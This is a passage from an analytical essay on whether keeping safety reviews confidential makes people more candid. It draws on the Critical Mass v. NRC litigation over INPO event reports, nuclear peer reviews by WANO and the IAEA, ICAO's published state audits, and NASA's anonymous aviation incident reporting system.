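- The reports that utilities must file with the NRC are public and often reveal human error, yet the NRC accepted that they were truthful as far as they went.
- A worker is more likely to keep quiet for fear of his employer than for fear of the public, and INPO's process did not hide its sources from their employers.
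- The NRC controlled the utilities' licences, so it could demand frankness from anyone in the industry.

The second argument is the strongest. INPO and the NRC answered at the hearing that the reports never led to discipline, and INPO later confirmed this in an affidavit. If that was true, workers may have had little to fear from their employers, and publicity would have been a new risk. But it could also mean that staff were willing to talk because they were assured they wouldn't be disciplined, in which case they might have kept talking after publication. The third argument is weaker, because the NRC can't penalise a worker for withholding a suspicion that it doesn't know he has.

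Jackson declined to choose between these accounts. He wrote that neither further sworn statements nor "a parade of witnesses" could settle in advance whether staff would become less frank. He ruled for the NRC because both it and INPO were convinced that people would be less candid. INPO would stop sharing its reports, the NRC would have to demand them, and the resulting litigation would turn partners into "wary allies". He held that this would make the NRC less efficient, a factor the 1987 panel had told him he could consider.

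In 1991 a second panel reversed him again. Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the record gave no basis for expecting that friction with INPO would significantly impair the NRC's work. He sent the case back for "testimony from working-level employees" on how much confidentiality affected their willingness to speak to INPO's analysts, which was the closest any court came to ordering a test of the candor argument.

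The test never took place. Judge Raymond Randolph, joined by Judge Stephen Williams, had written separately that he was bound by the 1974 test but thought it added a requirement not in the statute. The NRC and INPO asked for a rehearing, and the full court agreed, set aside the panel's ruling and took up the meaning of "confidential" itself.

### The 1992 rule

The full D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* on 21 August 1992. Judge James Buckley, who had dissented in part in 1987, wrote the opinion. He kept the 1974 test but confined it to information that people are required to give the government. Commercial information given voluntarily is exempt if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The agency has to prove that custom, but it no longer has to prove that publication would do harm.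 INPO sent its reports voluntarily and did not customarily publish them, so the NRC could withhold them.

Buckley reasoned that when the government compels information, it will receive something in any case but has to worry about whether the information is reliable, whereas when people volunteer information, it has to worry that they will stop. He called it "a matter of common sense" that breaking a promise of confidentiality would put future cooperation at risk.

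This is a sound argument about INPO as an organisation. INPO had told the district court unequivocally that it would stop sharing its reports voluntarily if the public could get them from the NRC. But the candor argument is about what plant employees tell INPO, and Buckley did not need to decide whether publication would change that. He mentioned in his account of the facts that the reports required candid comments from employees, but he did not return to the question Edwards had wanted answered.

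Critical Mass objected that agencies and industries could now agree to keep information from the public by calling the submission of it voluntary. It alleged that this had already happened, and that the NRC had planned much broader compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system and share the results. Buckley did not decide whether this was true. He replied that nothing in the Act requires an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public, and that the NRC could decide how best to get what it needed.

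The rule gave both sides a reason to prefer voluntary arrangements. Suppose the NRC wanted an analysis of a pump failure. If it ordered the utility to supply one and someone requested a copy, the NRC could withhold it only by showing that release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm or make such information less reliable. If the utility sent the same analysis voluntarily, the NRC would only have to show that the utility did not customarily publish such information. The utility's analysis would be better protected from disclosure, and the NRC would get it without a dispute. People living near the plant would have no say in the choice, even though it determined whether they could read the analysis.

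A regulator that relies on orders gets only what it knows to ask for, while a cooperative industry may volunteer analysis that the regulator would not have thought to request. The event reports seem to have been useful in this way, since the NRC's staff told Jackson that they contained some of the industry's best thinking on safety. The problem with the 1992 rule is that it applies equally to voluntary reports that contain only what the agency could have ordered.

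### The dissent

Ginsburg wrote the dissent, joined by Edwards, Chief Judge Abner Mikva and Judge Patricia Wald. She first argued that the 1974 test had been written for both voluntary and compelled information, and that its first half made most sense for voluntary submissions, because an agency that can compel information has less reason to fear losing it. Seven other appeals courts had adopted the test, and none had limited it to compelled information. The majority accepted that it had no good reason to overrule the test, but in her view it overruled a large part of it anyway.

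Her second argument was that judges would no longer check whether secrecy was reasonable. Under the new rule, a company could make a whole category of information confidential by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. An official would only have to agree with the company's description. She quoted a warning by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge in Boston, about the temptation for officials and businesses to "follow the path of least resistance" and call everything confidential. The majority also did not say whether the custom had to be the industry's or could be a single company's.

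Ginsburg also thought the majority had overlooked the Act's purpose. The Supreme Court had allowed blanket secrecy for criminal records held by the government because they reveal information about private citizens and little about the agency that stores them. But if the public could see which hazards INPO had described to the NRC, and what the NRC had done about them, it could judge whether the agency was doing its job. Congress had wanted exemptions read narrowly so that people could make such judgments.

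Ginsburg noted that the NRC had conceded it could compel production of the reports it was withholding, and compared this with a recent case about silicone breast implants. The manufacturer had voluntarily given the Food and Drug Administration animal test results and surveys of consumer complaints. A district judge ordered their release, reasoning that the agency could not claim disclosure would impair it if it could get exactly the same information by compulsion. Ginsburg expected the new rule to encourage appeals in cases like this, since companies do not customarily publish unfavourable results about their own products.

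The implant case shows the harm of the 1992 rule more clearly than INPO's reports do. Animal test results do not depend on whether a technician feels safe criticising a colleague, but INPO's interpretations of events might, and the NRC's power to compel reports only partly solves that problem. The test Ginsburg wanted to keep allowed for this, because the NRC could still have won by showing that its sources would say less if the reports were released.

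Critical Mass asked the Supreme Court to review the decision on 18 December 1992, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992). The court declined in March 1993, which ended the case but did not endorse the ruling.

### Did anyone measure candor?

The courts protected a promise of confidentiality without establishing how much candor it produced. The best evidence they had was the sworn statements that INPO and the NRC filed before the 1990 ruling. These deserve some weight because the witnesses were experienced and Critical Mass did not contradict them. But the witnesses worked for the two bodies that wanted the reports kept secret, and they were predicting how other people would behave. Jackson, who ruled for INPO and the NRC, said the question could not be settled in advance.

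He did have one piece of evidence about the value of confidentiality. After the hearing, INPO and the NRC filed statements at his request illustrating how the utilities' public reports related to INPO's. He compared the utilities' reports to a hospital's records of a patient's care, and INPO's to the proceedings of a committee of doctors reviewing the case. The statements were under seal, so the public could not judge the comparison. Even a large difference between the two kinds of report would not have proved the candor argument, because INPO's analysts may have produced better explanations through expertise and time rather than secrecy.

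Testimony from working-level employees would have helped, but they might also have overstated their need for confidentiality, since they had nothing to lose by asking for it. Evidence of what people did after a confidential report got out would have been more informative. For instance, INPO could have checked whether staff at Seabrook became less forthcoming once citizens' groups had its reports on the plant.

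The 1992 court also had no need to consider partial disclosure, because Buckley treated the INPO reports as confidential in their entirety. The Act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If the reports' value lay in the interpretation, as the witnesses said, the NRC could probably have released the factual passages without much effect on candor. But the public would have gained little, since it could already read most of the facts elsewhere. It would have learned more from a summary of the causes INPO had identified, without the employees' comments or the name of the plant. The parties fought over a broader question, and nobody asked whether staff would have objected to such a summary.

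### Argus Leader and the law today

The Supreme Court defined "confidential" in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through food stamps, the federal programme that helps poor people buy food. The lower courts ordered the data released because the retailers had not shown substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court reversed them, six to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. He rejected the 1974 test's requirement of substantial competitive harm and cited Randolph's 1991 D.C. Circuit opinion among the criticisms of that test.

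Breyer, by then a justice, dissented in part, joined by Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor. He would have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, though not necessarily substantial harm to its competitive position.

*Argus Leader* greatly reduced the advantage of volunteering information, because companies can now claim Exemption 4 for information they had to provide without showing substantial competitive harm. The government's promises now matter more. The court left open whether information can be confidential without any assurance of privacy, but Justice Department guidance from 2019 indicates that information generally isn't confidential if the agency made clear when collecting it that it would be published. A regulator can therefore keep the option of publishing information by saying in advance that it will. Legislators can also remove that option, as some have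 done by exempting AI companies' safety reports from public-records laws.

By contrast, a 2016 amendment lets an agency withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The court did not apply the amendment in *Argus Leader* because the request was older. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the relevant harm under Exemption 4 is harm to the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information.

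INPO's event reports would easily meet the test in *Argus Leader*, because INPO keeps them from the public and the NRC has promised to do the same. Under the approach in *Seife*, the NRC would also have to show that publication would hurt INPO, or perhaps its members, commercially. Jackson's remark about the utilities' profits in 1986 suggests how it might try. A court could then hear evidence about what a utility would lose if customers and investors read the reports, but none from technicians about what they would stop telling INPO.

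## WANO's private reviews and the IAEA's published ones

Nuclear plants host two kinds of international peer review. WANO keeps its reports confidential, while reports by the IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) can become public. According to Wahlström and colleagues, the two reviews have a similar structure and similar teams. Comparing them comes closer to a test of the candor argument than anything the American courts heard.

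### Who can see WANO's results

WANO's process relies on what Wahlström and colleagues call "full confidentiality between all parties involved". The team leader presents the final report to the operator's chief executive and the plant's manager. Other members can find results of operational peer reviews and some pre-startup reviews on WANO's member website, according to WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). Non-members can't use this database, so the least experienced companies may not have access, since a company preparing its first reactor may not have joined yet.

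WANO presents its reports to the operator's senior management, so a regulator that wants to read one seems to need an arrangement with the industry. The NRC has such an arrangement for American plants.

After Fukushima, WANO's members voted for reforms that included improving its credibility and visibility, according to WANO (2015). One of the twelve projects that followed was called "visibility and transparency". The Nuclear Plant Journal article on these projects uses "visibility" to mean telling outsiders about WANO's mission and "transparency" to mean sharing information within the membership. WANO sent members more tailored material, communicated with the public through various media and relaunched its public website in June 2018. The article mentions no change in who may read a review.

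Two of the other projects produced information that people living near a plant would want. WANO now sends chief executives a short report on the cause and consequences of any newsworthy event at a plant, partly so that they can answer their own stakeholders' questions. It also introduced a confidential rating that compares a plant's overall safety with the rest of the world's industry. The public instead gets statistics, which WANO publishes for 11 areas, including industrial accidents and unplanned automatic shutdowns, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010).

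### How an OSART report becomes public

Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), an operator requests a mission through its national regulator or another government body, 18 to 24 months in advance. Two IAEA staff members lead the team. The reviewers come from operators and technical support organisations, and need at least ten years' experience in the nuclear field and five in a supervisory or managerial post. Nobody from the host country may join the team. The review lasts about two and a half weeks.

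Before leaving, the team gives the plant the agreed Technical Notes, which the IAEA keeps restricted. The team leader then writes the official report. The operator and the regulator may comment on the draft, and the IAEA sends the final version to them and to the host government. After 90 days the IAEA lifts the restriction on the report, unless the host state asks for it to stay restricted.

Even after the restriction is lifted, the IAEA asks for consent before posting the full report online. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, the agency's website has the main conclusions of derestricted reports, and many hosts post the full reports. The IAEA also adds the results to a database that it shares on request with people in the nuclear industry. If a government does nothing, the industry can use the findings, but the public may see only the main conclusions.

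It is hard to tell how many full reports are public. The IAEA had carried out 213 missions by May 2022, but it says only that "many" hosts publish the reports. Its online calendar has a downloadable report on Russia's Kalinin plant but none on the follow-up missions to the Borssele plant in the Netherlands or to the head office of Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's plants. A missing report doesn't prove that the government objected, since the 90 days may not be over. The IAEA could remove this doubt by marking in the calendar which states have asked for secrecy.

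| | WANO peer review | OSART mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who hosts one | Every member, every four years | Plants whose operator and government ask for one |
| Who sees the full report | The operator's senior managers, and others by arrangement | The host government, regulator and operator, and the public if the host agrees |
| Standard applied | WANO's performance objectives and criteria | The IAEA's safety standards, which anyone can read online |
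| Overall rating | A confidential number | None |
| Follow-up | After about two years | After 12 to 18 months, with the results added to the report |

Because OSART missions are voluntary, many plants have no recent report to publish. GAO counted 155 missions through the end of 2009. France had hosted 21 of them, while the United States, with 104 reactors, had hosted six, and India, with 18, had hosted none. The IAEA's later total implies about five missions a year after that, for more than 400 reactors worldwide. In 2013 the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, told WANO's members that requests did "not appear to have increased" since Fukushima, even though the agency had called on every country with nuclear plants, in its action plan, to host a mission within three years (Dalton 2013, *IAEA Head Calls On Nuclear Plants To Ask For Osart Missions*). Fear of publication may have deterred some governments,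 but so may the cost or the WANO reviews their plants already hosted.

WANO has been discussing with the IAEA and others which outside reviews it could count as equivalent to its own. If it accepted the IAEA's OSART missions, a plant could meet its obligation to WANO with a review whose report might be published. Accepting them would also suggest that WANO doesn't think the possibility of publication ruins a review.

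### Is the published review blander?

Wahlström and colleagues thought that publication often made the IAEA's reports diplomatic, but they also mentioned another possible cause, that the reviews have "a certain official flavour" because governments agree to them. A team invited by a government might write politely even if nobody outside the plant would read its report.

The IAEA instructs its reviewers to be specific. For each problem, they must state the underlying weakness in one sentence, support it with facts and explain how it could affect safety. At least one fact must come from the plant's actual performance rather than its written programmes. Reviewers also cite the relevant IAEA standard and use a checklist that includes whether someone outside the team could understand the problem. They show how serious the problem is by writing what the plant "should" do in a recommendation, or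 what it "should consider" in a weaker suggestion.

An OSART review gives the plant several chances to soften the findings. Reviewers agree on the facts with plant staff each day, a plant representative attends the team's meetings, and the operator comments on the draft report. WANO's reviewers also check their observations with the plant in daily meetings, so negotiation alone would not make an OSART report blander than a WANO one. A bigger difference is that the regulator also comments on the OSART report, and the public may later read it.

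The IAEA could measure some of this softening, because it holds both the restricted Technical Notes and the final report for each mission. If recommendations in the notes often became suggestions in the report, that would be evidence of softening. But the comparison would miss anything that staff had decided not to tell the team.

Sweden has had both public and confidential reviews of the same utility. After a 1992 incident involving cooling-system strainers at the Barsebäck plant, teams led by senior officials reviewed the country's major nuclear utilities, including the State Power Board, and the reports were public. A small international team later reviewed the State Power Board's nuclear operations and kept its report confidential. Wahlström and colleagues mention these reviews but don't compare their findings. A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, since the reviewers and the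 circumstances had changed.

British regulators have published some very blunt reports, including the Health and Safety Executive's 2000 report on the falsification of fuel measurements at Sellafield. But the Executive had legal powers and was investigating a known problem, so it depended less than an OSART team does on what staff chose to volunteer.

The OSART process also rewards candor. Before the mission, a plant can declare a shortfall it has found itself and a plan to fix it. If the team agrees that the problem is real and the plant's efforts are reasonable, the report labels it as self-identified. This could make publication less damaging for plants that disclose their problems. In the worked example, a firm lost 20 from publicity whether it confessed or got caught. If it lost only 10 by confessing, a reviewer who would find half the flaws unaided could publish everything without discouraging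 firms from disclosing. A reviewer who would find a quarter could publish 45% of what it knew instead of 15%.

Those numbers are made up, and it is unclear whether newspapers or lawyers would treat a self-identified problem more leniently. Plants could also label small problems as self-identified to look good. Wahlström and colleagues note that some plants assess themselves before a WANO review partly to reduce the number of observations reviewers make.

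Residents could not learn from even a very blunt OSART report how safe their plant is compared with others. The missions do not try to assess a plant's overall safety performance, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. Counting the findings doesn't help much either, because OSART teams have found things to improve even at the best plants. The follow-up is more informative, because the team judges whether the plant has resolved each problem, made satisfactory progress or made insufficient progress. If a large share of the problems fall into the last group, the IAEA recommends another visit. Where the final report is public, residents can see that a plant still hadn't fixed a problem more than a year after being told about it, which neither INPO nor WANO would tell them.

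### Governments reviewing one another

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl accident, countries review one another's safety arrangements. The treaty has been in force since 1996 and carries no sanctions. Every three years, each country writes a national report on how it meets its obligations, and the others question it about the report at a meeting in Vienna. The April 2026 meeting had 87 parties, according to the French regulator ASNR's notice *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

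The public sees little of this process, although American officials told GAO in 1997 that it would bring countries' safety practices before the "bar of world public opinion". Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), countries post their questions and answers on a restricted database, then discuss each national report in groups that only parties to the treaty may attend. Each group agrees a report on every country it reviews, including any areas of concern, and this also goes on the restricted database. Journalists may attend the opening session and the adoption of a public summary of the whole meeting.

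For its 2010 report, GAO asked the 64 parties at the time whether the process worked. The 32 that answered ran 404 of the world's 437 reactors. The survey asked how effectively peer review encouraged countries to include various things in their national reports, and GAO published the answers.

| What peer review might encourage | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither | Somewhat ineffective | Don't know |
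|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overview of the nuclear programme | 17 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Describing and acknowledging problems | 13 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detail on measures to strengthen safety | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater accuracy | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence of learning from earlier reports | 10 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Enough technical detail to understand specific concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

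Thirty of the 32 parties that answered GAO thought that peer review encouraged countries to acknowledge problems. GAO promised not to identify them, so they had little reason to flatter the process, and the parties that didn't answer had similar characteristics. But these governments were judging a process they took part in, and the question did not cover what they had left out. Only 20 thought peer review was effective at getting enough technical detail, so some countries may have admitted a problem without giving enough detail for others to judge it.

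The survey also can't separate the effect of confidentiality from that of having to answer to peers. Some officials told GAO that confidentiality had made their countries' reports more comprehensive. About two-thirds of respondents thought the public probably or definitely shouldn't observe the meetings, but most wanted the public to have more access to the results.

Countries were slow to publish their own reports. For the first meeting in 1999, 23 of 46 parties posted them on the IAEA's public website, and for the third in 2005, 30 of 55 did. The number fell for the 2008 meeting, when eight countries that had posted their previous reports, including Japan and South Korea, did not. By 2014, 36 countries and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, were publishing. By July 2017, all 78 countries that were parties at that year's meeting had made their reports public, along with Euratom,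 according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017). Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who presided over the meeting, had made transparency one of his main objectives.

With universal publication, researchers could test the candor argument by checking whether countries that first published in 2017 acknowledged fewer problems in their next reports. The 2017 reports themselves would be a poor guide, since countries had submitted them before the meeting and may not have expected to publish them. GAO's survey was too early to measure any change.

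Countries also describe themselves in their national reports, and the questions other countries ask are harder to find. GAO was told that there were more than 4,000 questions for the 2008 meeting, but only five countries posted their questions and answers on the IAEA's public website. Countries did not always leave them off out of concern about candor. The United States had published its answers on the NRC's website but had not posted them on the IAEA's since 2002. GAO pointed this out to the NRC on 15 March 2010, and the answers were on the IAEA's website two days later. Slovenia and Switzerland had posted their questions and answers for all four meetings.

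Publishing the questions would also let more people check the reports. More than three-quarters of GAO's respondents said a lack of resources had kept them from sending representatives to all the group sessions, which take place at the same time. According to the NRC, some countries also lacked the staff to read the reports and write questions beforehand. Researchers and campaign groups can now read the national reports, but they can't easily tell which problems other governments have already raised or whether the answers were adequate.

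## Aviation: published audits of states and anonymous incident reports

Governments let the public see more of their reviews of one another in aviation than in nuclear power. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets world standards for civil aviation, audits how well each government supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control. It kept the results confidential at first, but now anyone can look up a country's scores, though ICAO usually publishes little of what its auditors wrote. The United States publishes incident reports by pilots and other aviation workers, after removing details that would identify who wrote them.

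### Why ICAO began publishing its audits

ICAO's auditors examine governments rather than airlines, so a country can score badly and still have a careful airline. Flight Safety Foundation (2006) lists the eight areas they cover: aviation legislation, operating regulations, the structure of the aviation authority, its technical staff, its technical guidance, licensing and certification, continuing surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems.

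The audits replaced a voluntary, confidential programme. In 1998 ICAO's Assembly, in which all member states vote, made audits mandatory and called for greater disclosure without specifying how much. Canada, Mexico, the United States and 37 European states wanted the reports to be detailed enough for other governments to judge a country's oversight. A group of 53 African states supported mandatory audits but said the findings should be confidential. Access then widened in stages.

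| Date | Who could read the results |
|---|---|
| Before 1999 | The government concerned and ICAO |
| 2002 | Every government could read summaries on a password-protected website |
| 2004 | The Assembly voted to open the full reports to every government |
| 2006 to 2008 | Governments agreed to let the public read at least a summary or a one-page chart |
| Today | Anyone can compare countries' scores online |

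ICAO had some reason to think that confidential audits were not getting problems fixed. According to ICAO, it had audited 181 states by July 2004, and all but eight had submitted a plan to correct their shortcomings. But when it followed up, it found that 36 states had not made adequate progress on their plans. France's representative on ICAO's governing Council proposed publishing the audit reports in full.

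Then six major accidents in August and September 2005 killed more people than all the accidents of 2004. In March 2006, the Council's president, Assad Kotaite, told a conference of national aviation chiefs that the public had been angry at the lack of response from some authorities. Some governments had also taken safety measures in their own airspace that others did not understand or accept. Kotaite argued that sharing information with each other and the public would help governments act together, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Conference* (2006).

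Six African states, Panama and Cuba wanted to share the results among governments but keep them from the public. According to FlightGlobal, they feared that publication would disadvantage their airlines or tourist industries. In the worked example, this concern corresponds to $L$, the harm from publicity. They were not making the candor argument, which is that officials would tell the auditors less.

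### How states gave their consent

ICAO had promised each government confidentiality in a written agreement, so it could not publish an existing report without that government's consent. The 2006 conference asked every state to consent as soon as possible, and no later than 23 March 2008. A state that consented could add comments on what it had improved since the audit. After the deadline, ICAO would name the states that had not consented in a press release and on its public website.

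States were free to refuse, but not to refuse quietly. The IAEA's reports on nuclear plants lack this feature.

About 70 states had consented by the end of the conference, according to ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006), but ICAO counted only 87 in May 2007. Five days after the deadline, ICAO named six states that had not consented: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. This implies that roughly 90 states consented in the ten months before the deadline. By 16 July 2008 the six had also consented, and ICAO announced that every state it had audited had agreed. Nancy Graham, an ICAO director, gave a slightly different count in a talk covered by FlightGlobal, 188 of 190 member states.

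The deadline and the threat of being named probably helped, but it also mattered that ICAO asked for so little. A state could meet the requirement with a one-page chart that scored each of the eight areas from 1 to 10 beside the world average. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that 14 states had published a full report from the round of audits that began in 2005, 14 had published only the chart, and another 47 had agreed to publish only the chart.

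The full reports averaged 152 pages. They described the effects of staff and money shortages and recorded which findings the government disputed. They were also fairly blunt about rich countries. The auditors found that Belgium, Canada and Norway, among others, had not properly informed ICAO about accidents and incidents. Indonesia's report, the longest at 272 pages, showed that the country fell short on 45% of what the auditors checked, against a world average of 40%. Indonesia's chart gave only a whole-number score out of ten for each area.

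Many governments published less in the second round than in the first. At least 18 of the states that chose the chart, including Australia, France, Sweden and the United Kingdom, had published a fuller summary report from the first round. But half of the 14 states that published full reports had released less in the first round, and Indonesia, Jordan, Sudan, and Trinidad and Tobago had released nothing. ICAO did not require states to explain their choice. The newer audits covered many more of ICAO's standards, so a full report could contain a greater number of embarrassing findings.

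ICAO also changed the agreement that a state signs before an audit, so that ICAO can publish the chart. A government that accepts an audit now in effect accepts some publication before it knows the result.

### What the public can see now

ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* is an online viewer that gives each country an "effective implementation" score for each category. Auditors put a standard set of questions to each state, leaving out any that do not apply to it, and the score is

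$$\text{effective implementation} = 100 \times \frac{\text{questions answered satisfactorily}}{\text{questions that apply}}.$$

The score lets readers compare countries, which the IAEA's reports on individual plants are not designed to do. But it measures the government that supervises an airline, while someone choosing a flight wants to know about the airline itself. It also gives every question equal weight, so a missing procedure can count as much as a missing inspector.

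Canada published the full report of its 2005 audit, in which it scored 95 out of 100. In a later audit it scored 64, according to AVweb's *Canada Barely Passes ICAO Audit*, which drew on coverage of a confidential report obtained by the Canadian Press news agency. The auditors had recommended that the government set up systems to monitor whether airlines complied with the rules, and ensure proper training and fatigue management for air traffic controllers. The lower score alone would have shown Canadians that something was wrong but not what it was, which they learned from a leak. Canada's transport ministry replied that ICAO had found no "significant safety concerns".

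ICAO records a "significant safety concern" when a government creates an immediate risk by letting an airline or other licence holder operate below the minimum standards. Under the procedure in ICAO's *Follow-up Action System on the Implementation of Safety Related Activities* (2008), ICAO confirms the finding within 15 days and normally gives the state two weeks to act. If the state does not respond appropriately, ICAO alerts every government through its secure website. On several occasions in the year before that paper, ICAO asked states to remove all aircraft from their registers and withdraw all licences, and it described the states as responsive. At that time the public could not see which states had a concern on file. ICAO's public viewer of audit results now includes a mention of these concerns, with a caution that a concern does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is deficient.

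ICAO keeps its security audits more confidential than its safety audits. In 2008, only the audited state and ICAO staff who needed them could read its reports on protection against attacks, and other governments were to get only a chart. The details would help an attacker, as would those in the NRC's letters on plant security.

### Did states become less cooperative?

States' cooperation with the audits seems to have improved after the decision to publish. At the 2006 conference, ICAO reported that it had never audited seven states, that seven others had not submitted a plan to correct their shortcomings, and that eight had submitted a plan but not had a follow-up visit. By July 2008, four states had never been audited, one had not submitted a plan, and four had not had a follow-up visit. ICAO audited 35 states in 2008, according to its *Annual Report of the Council 2008*. By January 2025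 it had carried out audit activities in 187 states, which make up 97% of its members and oversee 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO (2025).

Other things changed besides publication. In 2005 the Council approved a procedure for reporting states with serious and persistent shortcomings to all the other members, and in late 2006 ICAO set up a board of senior officials to press such states. Either could have prompted the remaining states to act. The findings before and after publication are also hard to compare, because ICAO widened the audits in 2005.

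ICAO published the results of its safety audits but kept those of its security audits confidential. In 2008 it found that the same states often caused concern in both. If publication had been the main obstacle, states should have done noticeably better in the confidential audits. A shortage of money and inspectors seems a more likely explanation.

A state can let auditors in without being frank with them, but ICAO depends less on frankness than INPO does. The state fills in a questionnaire and checklists before the visit, and the auditors then ask for its laws, manuals and inspection records. It loses the point if its officials cannot produce a record, so keeping quiet does not help. In the worked example, ICAO is a reviewer with a high $q$, who can publish more. But an inspector who knows that his colleagues sign off checks they never made could still keep that from ICAO, and well-kept records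 might hide it.

### One pilot's report

The American incident reporting system is designed to collect information that people would otherwise keep to themselves. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to land. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly survived, but the warning reached only United's pilots.

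The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted a way to hear about such near misses. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that the FAA realised people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore paid the space agency, NASA, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on 15 April 1976, according to NASA.

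Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too low. Nobody is hurt, and she does not know whether air traffic control noticed. She sends NASA a report that explains what happened and why, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. What happens next depends on what is in the report:

- If she describes an accident or a crime, the protections do not apply, and NASA passes the report to the authorities with her name on it.
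- If she describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, without identifying her.
- If the analysts need more detail, they can telephone her, which is why NASA does not accept reports that are anonymous from the start.

NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy, so it can no longer tell the FAA who she is.

The strip is also her evidence that she reported the mistake if the FAA learns of it some other way, such as from radar data. FAA regulations bar the agency from using the report itself against her, and under FAA policy it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within ten days. This policy applies only if the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and does not show that she is unfit to fly. She must also have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still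 record that she broke a rule, even when it waives the penalty.

NASA's *ASRS Database Online* lets anyone read incident reports by pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants. When analysts choose a report for the database, they remove the names of the reporter and the airline, reduce the date to a month and the time to a six-hour block, and add codes so that researchers can search for similar events.

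The published reports contain the kind of frank explanation that INPO and the NRC told the courts people would stop giving if it became public. NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its monthly safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Publication does not stop people from writing when nobody can identify them. But people who report are also protected from penalties, so the volume does not show how many would write if anonymity were their only protection. Readers also cannot find out which airline has a problem, because protecting the pilot requires hiding her employer.

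### Why the reports cannot be counted

The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is. If $F$ is the number of flights, $e$ the chance that a flight has a reportable event, and $r$ the chance that someone reports it, then the number of reports is roughly

$$R = F \times e \times r.$$

NASA knows $R$, and the FAA knows $F$. Nobody knows $e$ and $r$ separately, so a rise in reports per flight could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people are reporting more honestly. According to General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023), NASA expected 52% more reports in 2023 than in 2020. Much of that increase must come from $F$, because the pandemic had reduced air traffic in 2020, but we cannot tell from the total whether $e$ or $r$ also changed.

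A smaller programme had the same difficulty interpreting a fall in reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) collects reports from employees of its member companies, and the monthly number fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather, holiday traffic and improved safety may explain the fall, but that people may also have become less willing to report.

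The reporters are also self-selected. A pilot has a stronger reason to file if she thinks that radar caught her mistake than if she is sure that nobody noticed. The database therefore probably overrepresents errors that the FAA can detect. NASA does not check whether the reports are true.

The reports are still useful for finding hazards, since a single credible report of a misleading chart is enough to justify checking it. NASA expected to send 243 alerts in 2023, or about one for every 400 reports. The rest serve as material for research and training.

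### Part 193 and the data that airlines share

Airlines also have records that no single employee could supply, such as data from thousands of flights showing how often crews approach a runway too fast. Many airlines voluntarily share this data with the FAA. In 2001, under a 1996 law, the FAA issued a regulation (Part 193) that lets it promise to keep such information from the public.

Before the FAA can protect a type of information, it must find that disclosure would discourage people from providing the information, that receiving it helps the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety and security responsibilities. The FAA normally publishes the proposed decision and invites comments. It has protected flight data and employee reporting programmes in this way.

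Protected information can still come out in some circumstances. The FAA may disclose it

- as a summary without identifying details, to explain why a policy or regulation needs to change;
- to correct a danger to safety or security that remains uncorrected;
- for a criminal investigation or prosecution;
- to comply with the law on warning of threats to civil aviation.

The exception for uncorrected dangers gives an airline a reason to fix a problem it has disclosed. INPO's agreement with the NRC has no equivalent for the public. But under the FAA's rule, the agency "may" disclose such dangers, so passengers depend on its judgement, which they usually cannot check because they do not know what the agency has received.

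Congress let the head of the FAA decide, for each type of information, whether publishing it would make people share less. As in *Critical Mass*, an agency that wants the information is making the prediction. The public can comment, which is an improvement, but commenters cannot see the data, so they can't easily tell whether a summary would have been enough.

The protection binds the FAA and any agency it gives the information to, but it does not cover the airline's own copy. A plaintiff can ask a court to order the airline to produce that copy, so the airline's lawyers might still advise it to write less down.

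### What each design depends on

ICAO's scheme needs a standard set of questions, because a government judged by a different test from its neighbours would have good grounds to refuse publication. It also needs each state's consent, since ICAO cannot force a country to admit its auditors. Consent was easier to get because nearly 190 states received the same request at the same time, so a refusal stood out. A scheme with a handful of members could not count on this, because two or three refusals would make refusing look normal.

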